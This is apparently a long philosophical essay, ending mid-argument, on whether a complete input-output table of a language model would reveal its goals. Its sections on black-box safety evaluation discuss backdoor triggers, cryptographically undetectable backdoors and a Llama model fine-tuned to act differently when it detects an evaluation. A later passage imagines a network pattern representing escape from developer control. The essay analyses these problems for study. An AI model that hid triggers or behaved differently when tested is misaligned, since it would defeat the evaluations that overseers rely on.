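# Whether a complete input-output table would settle what an AI system wants

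## What the table contains and what it would settle

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A complete input-output table would list these probabilities for every sequence the network can accept. Nobody could compile such a table, but imagining one helps separate two reasons for being unsure what an AI system wants. Developers judge their systems largely by testing them, and tests cover a very small part of what a system may encounter. If limited testing is the only difficulty, the complete table would show what the system's goals are. Otherwise, the same table could be consistent with different goals, depending on how people read the outputs, what the outputs are connected to, how the network produces them, or which of several accurate descriptions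 of the behaviour counts as the goal.

Here, saying that a chess program "wants" to win means that its moves are directed at winning and that a move that loses the game is a failure by the program's own standard. It need not imply that the program has feelings.

### The size of the table

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that fits any model of this type. A network with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, the longest input it accepts, is a function from the set of all sequences of up to K tokens to the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Each row of the table contains one sequence and the distribution the network returns for it.

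With a vocabulary of T tokens and sequences of up to K tokens, the table has T + T² + … + T^K rows. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the longest sequences have 1,000, there are 10^5000 rows of full length, and the shorter sequences add about one row for every 100,000 of these. Each row holds 100,000 probabilities. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10^9632 and compare it with the 5 × 10^11 tokens in the model's training text.

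In most rows, the input is gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of meaningful contexts grows as T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next and is far smaller than T. If b were ten, 10^1004 of the 10^5000 rows would have meaningful inputs. The table still has to include the gibberish rows, because a network may respond to a meaningless string in a way that matters.

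Writing out a complete table is feasible for a very small network. Zekri and colleagues trained a miniature GPT-style model on a string of forty 0s and 1s that followed a parity rule. Its context window was three digits, so there were only 14 possible inputs, the strings of one, two or three binary digits. They prompted the model with all 14 and wrote out the full results as a 14-by-14 matrix.

Each response in the table is a probability distribution over the next token, before sampling. When a chatbot writes an answer, a separate procedure draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the input and runs the network again. A transcript therefore shows only the tokens that happened to be drawn, whereas the table covers even a one-in-a-million continuation that no tester ever sees. The operator can also change the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before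 the draw, and this can change the output considerably. The miniature model of Zekri and colleagues settled into its long-run pattern of strings after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but not within a million steps at temperature 0.2. The table still contains all the necessary information, because anyone who has the probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate those at another temperature by raising each one to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to add up to 1.

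This section assumes that we have the complete table and unlimited time to read it. This does not imply that the network works by looking answers up. A printed table of sines correctly describes what a calculator's sine key does, even though the calculator may contain no such table. Similarly, a network that computes its responses could have the same input-output table as a device that only retrieves them, such as the conversation machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. Whether the two would then want the same things is a separate question.

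### Policies and reward functions

Formal work on goals takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the sequence of tokens so far and the action is the next token. The table, read as behaviour, is therefore already a policy.

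A reward function gives a numerical score to each state and action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual form in language model training, where every token scores zero until the network emits the marker that ends its response, and the completed response then receives its score. Developers write or train this kind of reward function. Researchers also use reward functions to represent whatever an agent is trying to bring about, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The two can differ, since a network may learn to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. When people ask what a system wants, they are asking about the second kind of reward function.

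The claim that a reward function can represent any goal is a substantive assumption. Researchers call it the reward hypothesis and credit it to Richard Sutton. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which it holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express a goal that involves outcomes with no common measure, or outcomes that the agent cannot rank against each other. Results about reward functions therefore apply only to goals that fit on a single scale. The table contains a policy but no reward function, so for these goals the exact question is whether the reward function is identifiable from the policy. It is identifiable if the policy fixes it uniquely, or fixes it up to harmless changes such as doubling every score.

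### What a full table rules out

Much of the current worry about AI systems concerns rows of the table that nobody has looked at. A network might behave normally on almost every input but quite differently on inputs that contain some rare phrase, because someone planted the phrase as a trigger or because training happened to leave one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many random inputs a tester needs to find such a trigger. If a fraction ε of the test inputs sets it off, the tester needs 1/ε inputs on average to hit one, and ln(1/η)/ε inputs to reduce the chance of missing it to η. For a trigger in one input out of a thousand, that means 1,000 inputs on average, 2,996 for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. For a trigger in one input out of a billion, 95% confidence would take about three billion inputs. Choosing each query based on earlier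 answers may not help, because in the worst case Srivastava constructs, the triggering inputs are scattered so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned so far.

Deliberate concealment can make the search even harder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can alter a classifier so that no efficient tester with query access could find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ, although such inputs exist. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say that an exhaustive search would expose the backdoor they construct. Both backdoors stay hidden because the search would take too much computation. Assuming a complete table removes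 that obstacle, because the table already includes the responses to the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

The table also separates goals that agree during training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Reaching the coin and moving right require the same moves in every training level, so success in training is no evidence for one goal over the other. The two goals require different moves when the coin is somewhere else, and the complete table includes those cases. The only goals it cannot separate are coextensive ones, which require the same response in every row.

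### Tests that the system can recognise

Testing has another weakness when the system under test can pick up signs that a test is going on. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of statistical identification. An alignment hypothesis, written θ, specifies how a system behaves in every possible history of interaction, perhaps by way of internal objectives or constraints. Each hypothesis implies a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the history h and a signal z, where z is anything available to the system that correlates with being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

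1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a limited set of histories, which is part of the set of all possible histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies depend on z.
3. There are two different hypotheses whose policies coincide on the observed histories and diverge on others.

Therefore, no test confined to the observed histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a given test transcript is the product of the evaluator's probabilities for the prompts and the policy's probabilities for the responses, averaged over z. The evaluator's part is the same under both hypotheses, and so is the policy's part, by the third assumption. So each transcript has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does any score computed from transcripts.

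The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, because the third nearly states the conclusion. It is more useful as a list of what a person has to deny to claim that passing a test establishes a system's alignment. Santos-Grueiro adds two demonstrations that the assumptions are easy to satisfy. The first is a simulated grid in which an agent must cross a bridge past deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half the time outside them. One agent avoids lava regardless of the guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever they are sparse. Over 100,000 simulated episodes under each condition, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test layouts and 0.024% outside them, while the second failed 0.008% and 48.381% of the time.

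For the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to output one label when its opening instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. With the wording used in training, the model gave the right label for every held-out prompt. When the instructions were paraphrased, it gave the right label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds of them. The labels are arbitrary and the switch between them was trained in deliberately, so the experiment is evidence that an ordinary network can contain such a policy, but it doesn't measure how often networks acquire one by accident.

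Both demonstrations depend on some rows being unknown. In a complete table, the observed histories are all the histories, so the theorem's first assumption is false. The third also fails, because it requires two policies to differ on a history the evaluator hasn't seen. This holds even though the table is finite, because the theorem applies only when the evaluator sees just part of the possible histories. For the grid, the table would include the layouts with few guardrails. For the Llama model, it would include the original announcement and every paraphrase of it, so a reader could see both the switch and how closely it depends on particular words.

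This holds provided that the signs of testing reach the model as input, because the theorem lists z separately from the history and a table has rows only for inputs. The signs Santos-Grueiro mentions include prompt formatting, interaction history, sampling parameters and deployment metadata. For a language model with fixed weights, formatting and history consist of tokens, so they are already in the rows. Metadata such as the date matters only if software writes it into the prompt, which also puts it in a row. The sampling temperature acts after the network has responded, and it can influence later responses only through the tokens it helped select. If a sign arrived through another channel, such as a camera, or if an operator used one set of weights for the tests and another for the public, the system would not be the one the table describes, and the theorem would apply again. The remedy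 is to count the extra channel as part of the input, which makes the table larger but leaves it the same kind of table.

Santos-Grueiro calls a hypothesis verifiable when no other hypothesis implies the same distribution of observations. The full table would distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different policies, but not two that imply the same policy everywhere and differ only in the objective they use to explain it. The theorem doesn't cover such a pair, because its third assumption requires a divergence somewhere.

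### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the difficulty about such pairs for human beings in an essay that the AI Alignment Forum later included in its series on value learning. He was examining a plan in which an AI system observes a person, infers what the person wants, and helps to bring it about. To isolate the hard part, he assumed that the system has unlimited computation and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it assumes no shortage of data, and he judged it wide open.

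His reason is that an assistant that merely reproduced the table would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, it would have to know which of her responses to keep and which to discard, and that requires a model of how she falls short of her own aims. If she resolves to save money in one row and spends it in another, both rows record her behaviour accurately, and nothing in the table marks either as a lapse. Machine learning normally chooses between models by their accuracy, but that doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of the person leads only to imitation of her. Someone has to judge which behaviour is a mistake, and a later theorem about reward functions makes precise how little the behaviour itself constrains that judgement.

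Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, describes the dilemma in practical terms. The simplest way to infer people's goals is to assume that they achieve them optimally, which is false. The alternative is to program in exactly how they fall short, but nobody knows this. Shah tried to learn people's shortcomings and goals at the same time.

Christiano expected the missing model of error to be hard to write. He describes human decisions as the product of messy, interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he doubted that a model of human imperfection would be any simpler than a complete model of human behaviour. He thought progress in cognitive science might well lead to the conclusion that the question was not well defined. If a principled account of what the brain is optimising were required, he thought the most likely answer was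 "reproductive success", which is not the answer someone trying to help the person needs.

He made an exception for narrow domains where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right, such as a driver picking the best route with some random noise. Inference from behaviour has worked well enough in those cases. His doubts were about much larger decisions, such as how to design a city or run a company. This suggests that the problem could be mild for a system with one limited job and severe for a general one.

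The motive for asking is somewhat different for an AI system. Christiano wanted to know a person's goals so that a machine could serve them better than she could. Someone who has a network's table can already predict every response it will give, but would want to know its goals in order to tell its failures from its successes, for example, or to anticipate what a more capable successor with the same goals would do. In both cases, the obstacle is that somebody has to decide whether an odd row expresses the goal or is a failure to achieve it before the row can count as evidence about the goal.

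### A table with four rows

An example with a table small enough to print shows that more data would be of little help. An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. A coin lies in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5. The agent's input is the coin's position. For each input, it outputs one move, left or right, with probability 1.

| Coin in cell | Agent moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | right |
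| 2 | left |
| 4 | right |
| 5 | right |

A tester who had tried only cells 4 and 5 could not have told an agent that always goes towards the coin from one that always goes right. The row for cell 2 rules out "always right", and the row for cell 1 rules out "always towards the coin". The table does therefore settle that neither rule accurately describes the agent's behaviour, and it leaves no cell untested.

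Several accounts still fit all four rows. Perhaps the agent wants the coin but can see only one cell to its left, and heads right when it sees nothing. In that case, the first row is a mistake. Perhaps it wants to reach the right-hand end, and a coin directly to its left distracts it. Then the second row is the mistake. Or perhaps it wants the coin but wants even more to avoid cell 1, and makes no mistakes. These accounts differ on what would count as helping the agent and on what it would do if it could see farther.

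Other questions come before the choice between these accounts. The table uses the words "left" and "right", but a network's outputs are only symbols, perhaps 0 and 1, and somebody has to supply their meanings. The effect of an output also depends on the environment. If an engineer installed the agent's motor backwards, the same four outputs would carry it towards the coin only when the coin lay in cell 1. The table also leaves the mechanism open. Four stored instructions would produce it, and so would a program that estimates distances and compares them. It is not obvious that both of these want something, or want the same thing. Even if the meaning of the symbols, the wiring and the program were all known, someone would still have to show that these facts favour one of the three accounts, or justify using some further rule, such as a preference for the simplest description, to choose between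 them.

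## Thought experiments: the same table produced by different mechanisms

### Block's conversation machine

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a very simple machine could pass a conversational test of intelligence if it had a large enough table of stored replies. Ned Block later rediscovered the idea and used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that two systems could respond identically to every possible input, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. He called this view psychologism. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, which slow thinkers have as well as quick ones.

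His target was a definition based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block repaired the definition several times before attacking it:

1. To be intelligent is to pass the test. On this version the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck.
2. To be intelligent is to be disposed to pass the test. This allows for luck but still depends on the judge, who might mark a machine down for its odd style or fall for a trick. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA fooled people in short conversations with 200 lines of code that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them.
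3. To be intelligent is to be disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages. Block assumed for the sake of argument that somebody could define "sensibly" without circularity. But an intelligent person who has a reason to act stupid lacks this disposition.
4. To be intelligent is to have the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages.

Block describes a disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of statements of the form "if this input occurs, the system emits that output", and a complete input-output table is such a set. A capacity also covers what the system would do under other internal conditions, such as having a motive to answer. Because Block's final definition uses capacities, the behaviourist can appeal to everything in the table and somewhat more.

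Block then described a machine that has the capacity but, in his view, no intelligence. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because people can type only so much in that time. The programmers keep the conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they write them as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

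Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches strings. He concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and therefore that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He granted that he had not shown that the machine could duplicate a real person's responses. But if its programmers had a psychological theory of one such person, Aunt Bertha, that let them work out exactly what she would say, she and the machine would have the same input-output table. A machine that also stored a probability for each reply could match a language model's table in the same way.

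Block's argument rules out intelligence only in systems whose processing is too simple, such as the conversation machine. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked on quite different principles. He could not say exactly how rich the processing must be, but argued that he didn't have to, just as we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive even if nobody has a better one.

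He also denied that he was changing the meaning of "intelligent". Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop taking his moves as evidence of his intelligence, although the moves are as good as ever. The example supports the claim that we care how a performance comes about. It gives weaker support to the claim about complete tables, because a full record of what Jones would do in other situations, such as against a single opponent, would expose him.

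### From intelligence to wanting

Even if Block is right about intelligence, it doesn't follow that his machine wants nothing. People say that a hungry animal wants food without first deciding whether it can reason. Block says in a footnote that the machine has no mental states, but he gives no separate argument for this. He thought philosophers had already refuted behaviourist accounts of desire, mainly with an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach.

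How a person acts on a desire depends on her beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants an ice cream cone may refuse one because she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or because she would rather not owe a favour. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also produce the same behaviour. One person may take the cone because she wants it, and another because she wants above all to look like someone who wants it. These cases count against the behaviourist view that wanting a cone consists in being disposed to take one when somebody offers it.

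A complete table would separate many such pairs. If the pretender cares only about appearances, she will leave the cone alone when she is sure nobody is watching, and the table includes a row for that situation. The two people match in every row only if she keeps up the pretence in every possible situation, including those in which it has no purpose. A behaviourist can then reasonably ask what makes it a pretence, and the answer would have to refer to something inside her.

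The corridor agent from the four-row example, which moves left only when the coin is in cell 2, shows what that could be. Here are three devices that an engineer could build to behave in this way:

- A coin-seeker stores a target, the coin, and heads for it, but its sensor reaches only one cell to the left. When it detects nothing, it goes right.
- An end-seeker stores the right-hand end as its target, but a separate circuit pulls it towards any coin directly to its left.
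- A list-reader holds four instructions, one for each position of the coin.

All three have the same table. Suppose the engineer extends the sensor by one cell. The coin-seeker will go left when the coin is in cell 1, while the end-seeker will still go right. The list-reader has no separate setting for sensor range, so the engineer can only rewrite its instructions one at a time, and changing one leaves the other three as they were.

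Block's example compares an intelligent system with an unintelligent one, which corresponds to comparing the coin-seeker with the list-reader. Determining what an AI system wants also requires comparing two systems that both have goals, like the coin-seeker and the end-seeker. If their stored targets count as goals, systems with different goals can produce the same table. A behaviourist could reply that calling one component a target and another a distraction already assumes what is in dispute. But the devices respond differently to the same modification, whatever their parts are called. This difference matters in practice because developers often modify networks by training them further or connecting them to new sensors and tools.

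### Putnam's super-spartans

Hilary Putnam had earlier used thought experiments about pain to separate a mental state from the behaviour that usually goes with it. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965), which he read as a paper in 1961, attacked logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds mean the same as statements about actual and potential behaviour. It also rejected a weaker version, on which a statement about pain at least implies something about how people normally behave.

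Putnam imagines a community of super-spartans who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince or scream. They still report pain, in pleasant, even voices. After millions of years, their children are born with these beliefs, so even infants don't cry. In a further version, the X-world, people also suppress the reports and pretend not to know the word "pain". An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he shows nothing. Putnam concludes that pain leads to particular behaviour only in combination with beliefs, desires and attitudes, so the statement that someone is in pain does not by itself imply anything about their behaviour.

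This is a strong argument against defining pain by what people actually do, but it is weaker when the data include everything they would do. Putnam himself supposes that outsiders convert an adult super-spartan to their way of thinking, after which he winces like anyone else and says that his pains are no more intense than before. A complete table has rows for the conversations that would convert each super-spartan, whether or not anyone ever holds them. In those rows, people who had been hiding pain would start to show it, while people who had none presumably would not. To match the two groups in every row, Putnam would have to add that no argument, threat or offer could make an X-worlder show pain. He doesn't say this, although nothing in his story rules it out.

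Putnam thought the X-worlders' pain could be detected. He imagined scientists discovering waves from human brains that a simple scheme decodes into English sentences matching people's unspoken thoughts. If the same scheme turned the X-worlders' brain waves into coherent complaints of pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain. He accepted that later evidence could overturn this conclusion, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into boasts about having fooled the Earthlings. So two people with identical tables might differ in a way that scientists could discover only by examining their brains.

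The example also fits desire less well than it fits pain. An X-worlder's pain is a feeling, and a feeling could perhaps exist without any effect on behaviour. His wish to scream is easier to compare with a goal, and in every row of the table his wish not to disgrace his family outweighs it. The stronger wish explains what he does, so the table is a fair guide to his overall aims even though it omits the weaker one. An AI system with a permanently suppressed desire would behave exactly like one without it. The difference could matter to the system's welfare, or to developers who unknowingly trained away whatever was suppressing the desire.

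### Lookup tables and real networks

Many people object that Block's machine could not exist. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), developed this reply with a task simpler than conversation. His main target was John Searle's Chinese Room, a related thought experiment, but he applied the point to Block as well. A person in a room receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. A book that gave the answer for every possible list would need 10^200 entries, but the universe contains only about 10^100 atoms, by Levesque's estimate. He thought engineers could build a store of about 10^20 entries at most, which would cover only the sums of two ten-digit numbers.

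Book B, by contrast, is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of single-digit sums and rules for adding a digit to a running total, working down a column and carrying to the next. Someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody has told him so. Levesque argued that once the lists are too long for a lookup table, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart and combine the results, which is addition. He thought it absurd to suppose that an unrestricted conversation would be easier to fake than a sum.

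Block had anticipated the objection and calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour-long test uses 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible strings. He replied that behaviourists were offering an account of the concept of intelligence, and that a counterexample need only be possible to refute a claim about a concept. Levesque's count shows that behaviour, together with the limits of physical storage, can be excellent evidence about mechanism. That is compatible with Block's reply and with his claim that the mechanism is what makes a system intelligent.

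Now suppose that the network is real and we know it only through its input-output table. Nobody then has to build a giant lookup device, so the impossibility of building one is no objection to asking what we could learn from the table. Levesque's argument still implies that the network must compute most of its responses, because even a trillion stored numbers could not hold a separate answer for each of the table's 10^5000 rows.

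The same products can be computed in different ways. Levesque mentions that the usual school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while a method published in 1962 takes about n^1.58. Both produce the same answers, and he counts both as multiplication. By analogy, two networks with different mechanisms might have the same goal. But the analogy doesn't show that two networks with the same table must have the same goal, because the correct product of each pair of numbers is already known, and nobody has a comparable standard for identifying a network's goals.

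Another reply to Block is that the builders did the thinking. Block himself says that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers can say that Jones thought of it. A defender of behaviourism might conclude that there is a mind behind the intelligent behaviour, and that Block looked for it in the wrong place. Block answered that the machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had come into being through a cosmic accident, with no builders. That answer again relies on the judgement that string matching is too simple to count as thought.

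The point about builders applies less well to a real language model. Its developers did not write its replies, and most of the rows of its table contain strings that no one has ever considered. It may repeat some passages from memory, but that can change during training. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network got every training example right but did poorly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and was accurate on new examples too. It then lost the memorised answers. A complete table would distinguish the memorising network from the later one, because they answer the new examples differently. Memorisation is undetectable from behaviour only when it covers every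 row, as in Block's machine.

Another reply is to accept that the machine thinks and wants. Block was not sure what he would say if psychologists discovered that human beings work by searching stored strings, but he allowed that he might then have to call his machine intelligent. Few people would conclude from such a discovery that nobody had ever wanted anything. This suggests that our confidence that the machine has no desires depends partly on believing that we are built differently. Accepting that the machine has desires implies that a real network's mechanism makes no difference to whether it has goals. The table would then contain the relevant behaviour, although more than one combination of beliefs and desires might still explain it.

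### Dispositions or internal representations

Whether to accept that reply depends on what a desire is. Goldstein and Levinstein compare two families of theories. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett, who treats attitudes as patterns in behaviour, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour. Its internal states are not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system must have an internal state that represents what it believes or desires and plays the right causal role.

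If Block's machine had Aunt Bertha's dispositions, Stalnaker's definition would give it her desires. A representationalist could reply that it lacks them because nothing in the machine represents what she wants. But even someone who thinks that desires are purely dispositional may need more than the table. The two corridor devices, the coin-seeker and the end-seeker, respond alike to every coin position but would respond differently if their sensors improved. A dispositional theory that counts what a system would do after such a change can give them different desires. The table doesn't show this difference, because its rows cover only inputs to the unmodified system.

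For actual language models, Goldstein and Levinstein find the behavioural evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But users set these agents' objectives, and a typical agent starts each session without any memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

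Behaviour that changes from one conversation to another has two possible explanations. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the outputs, in which case some of them may not express what the model believes. More testing would show how unstable the behaviour is, and a complete table would show this exactly, but the same table could describe either many short-lived agents or one agent that adapts to each user.

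Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists are better placed to make progress, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. A 2024 preprint of their paper gives the example of a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a separate classifier, to read the state of each square from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

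A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, because the probe might be reconstructing the board from a record of the moves. Researchers can check whether the model uses it by editing the activations. In a simplified version of the test, one number in the activations is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. Researchers give the model moves that make the square black, then change the number to −1. If the model then chooses its next move as though the square were white, that is strong evidence that the number is part of how it keeps track of the board. The edited run has the same input as the ordinary run but a different output, so the table doesn't include its result. The same kind of edit could distinguish the coin-seeker from the end-seeker without changing the corridor.

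### Whether internal states need a role in behaviour

Examining a system's internals may not be enough to settle what it wants either. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) examine what they call propositional interpretability, the attribution of attitudes such as belief and desire to language models. They associate the approach with David Chalmers (2025) and with Goldstein and Levinstein. They object to a common method in which researchers find an internal representation, check it against a list of features typical of beliefs or desires, and conclude that the model has a belief or desire.

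Their clearest example concerns belief. A contractor may plan on the assumption that materials will cost the maximum without believing that they will, which philosophers call acceptance. Acceptance can guide action across many domains, just as belief does, so a probe that finds a claim represented as true may have found either. Researchers can tell them apart by varying the circumstances, because acceptance changes with what is practically at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another. The concepts that researchers bring to the network can also affect what they find. Friedman and Duede report that, in the Othello work, classifying by colour gave very different results from classifying by whose turn it is.

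Friedman and Duede make a similar case about desire. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, use a list of typical features. A system that desires something tends to act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, and to notice information relevant to it. On this account, a system has the desire if it has enough of these features. Many of them are dispositions, and Friedman and Duede suspect that observing how a system chooses in different environments will be an important way to test for them. If so, even perfect access to the system's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for telling what it desires.

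A complete table would answer much of their complaint, because it gives the model's behaviour in every context that an input can describe. On a representational theory, we would still need to look inside the model, since a state must exist to have a role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the state must both exist and have such a role. They note that even on Fodor's view, beliefs have to play the right role in the larger system, and they doubt that representations which fail to guide behaviour stably across prompts would count as beliefs.

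Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a network that seems to represent escaping from its developers' control, and that deleting the pattern would change no row of the table. Perhaps nothing in the network could ever use the pattern. On the view that desires need a role in behaviour, it would then be no more a desire than an unread sentence in a file. Or the pattern might be like the X-worlder's wish to scream, with a second mechanism that stops it from affecting the output in every row. To tell these cases apart, researchers could disable other parts of the network and see whether the pattern begins to affect the output. Even if it did, they would still have to decide whether they had uncovered a goal or broken a mechanism that was part of one. Stuart Armstrong has studied a similar difficulty in formal models of irrational agents.

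## Thought experiments: what the output strings mean and whose they are

The rows of a language model's table contain only strings and probabilities. Before anyone can read a goal off them, the strings need meanings. Suppose a shop uses a network to decide refund claims, and the network answers each claim with one of two words:

| Claim | Output |
|---|---|
| Faulty kettle, genuine receipt | approve |
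| Faulty kettle, forged receipt | deny |

If "approve" and "deny" have their ordinary English meanings, the network pays honest customers and turns away cheats. If "approve" instead means refusing to pay and "deny" means paying, the network appears to reward fraud, even though both rows are unchanged. Whether a complete table would rule out this swap depends on how far the relations among strings fix their meanings, a problem philosophers worked on long before language models existed.

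### Quine and Putnam on rival readings

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help only if the linguist already knew which expression meant "the same". A rival translator can translate that expression as "a stage of the same series as" and still take "gavagai" to mean a rabbit stage. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of the same sentence.

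His claim therefore concerns complete data about verbal behaviour, much like a full input-output table. But his speakers also respond to passing rabbits, and he thought translations could diverge less when a sentence was closely tied to what people see and hear. The table for a network that accepts only text has no rows linking words to sights or sounds. If the network also accepts images, its table connects the word "rabbit" with certain patterns of pixels, which narrows the possible translations for anyone who knows how cameras produce those patterns.

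The rabbit example poses little problem for identifying a goal, because an animal that hunts rabbits chases the same things as one that hunts rabbit stages.

In *Reason, truth and history*, Putnam (1981) gave a more general method for constructing rival readings. It starts with any rearrangement of the objects in the world, such as one that swaps Paris and Rome and leaves everything else alone. Each name then refers to whatever takes the place of its usual bearer, and each description applies to whatever takes the place of the things it usually applies to. "Paris" now refers to Rome, and "is in France" now applies to Rome, Lyon and Marseille but not to Paris. "Paris is in France" is still true, because the name and the description have changed in the same way. The same goes for every other sentence that describes these objects, so a list of all the true sentences would not show which reading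 was correct.

Putnam also showed how to keep each sentence true in the same possible circumstances. He defined "cat*" and "mat*" so that, if a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, they apply to cherries and trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats. Otherwise they apply to cherries and quarks, and no cherry is ever on a quark. "A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the circumstances in which a cat is on a mat. Putnam did not accept that reference is this uncertain. As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, he thought the absurd result refuted metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our ways of describing it. (His Twin Earth example, which changes the speakers' surroundings, is a separate argument.)

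An agent that made sure a cat* was on a mat* would also make sure that a cat was on a mat. So if a goal is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about, this version of the argument changes which objects the individual words refer to but doesn't change the goal. A reading that reversed the refund network's goal would have to change which circumstances make a sentence true.

### What the other rows exclude

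The natural reply is that the network's table has far more than two rows. In some rows, the network completes "To approve a claim is to" with "accept it and pay". In others, it translates "approve" into French, or answers "£50" when asked how much a customer has if she starts with £30 and the shop approves her refund of £20. Someone who swaps the meanings of "approve" and "deny" and changes nothing else has to say that the network gets the definition, the translation and the sum wrong, although it is otherwise good at all three tasks. The table has rows for every definition, paraphrase and word problem that fits in the context window, so this reply rules out almost any rival reading that a person would think of.

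It doesn't exclude a reading that changes the meanings of all the related expressions together. Such a reading pairs each possible situation with a mirror situation in which the receipts are the same but the paid and unpaid claims are swapped, and the customers' bank balances differ accordingly. A sentence then counts as true in a situation if it would ordinarily be true in the mirror situation. On this reading, "approved", "accepted", "paid" and their French translations all apply to unpaid claims, and "She has £50" describes the customer who still has £30.

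If [S] is the set of situations in which a sentence S is ordinarily true, and m(w) is the mirror of situation w, the new reading makes S true in the set

[S]* = {w : m(w) is in [S]}.

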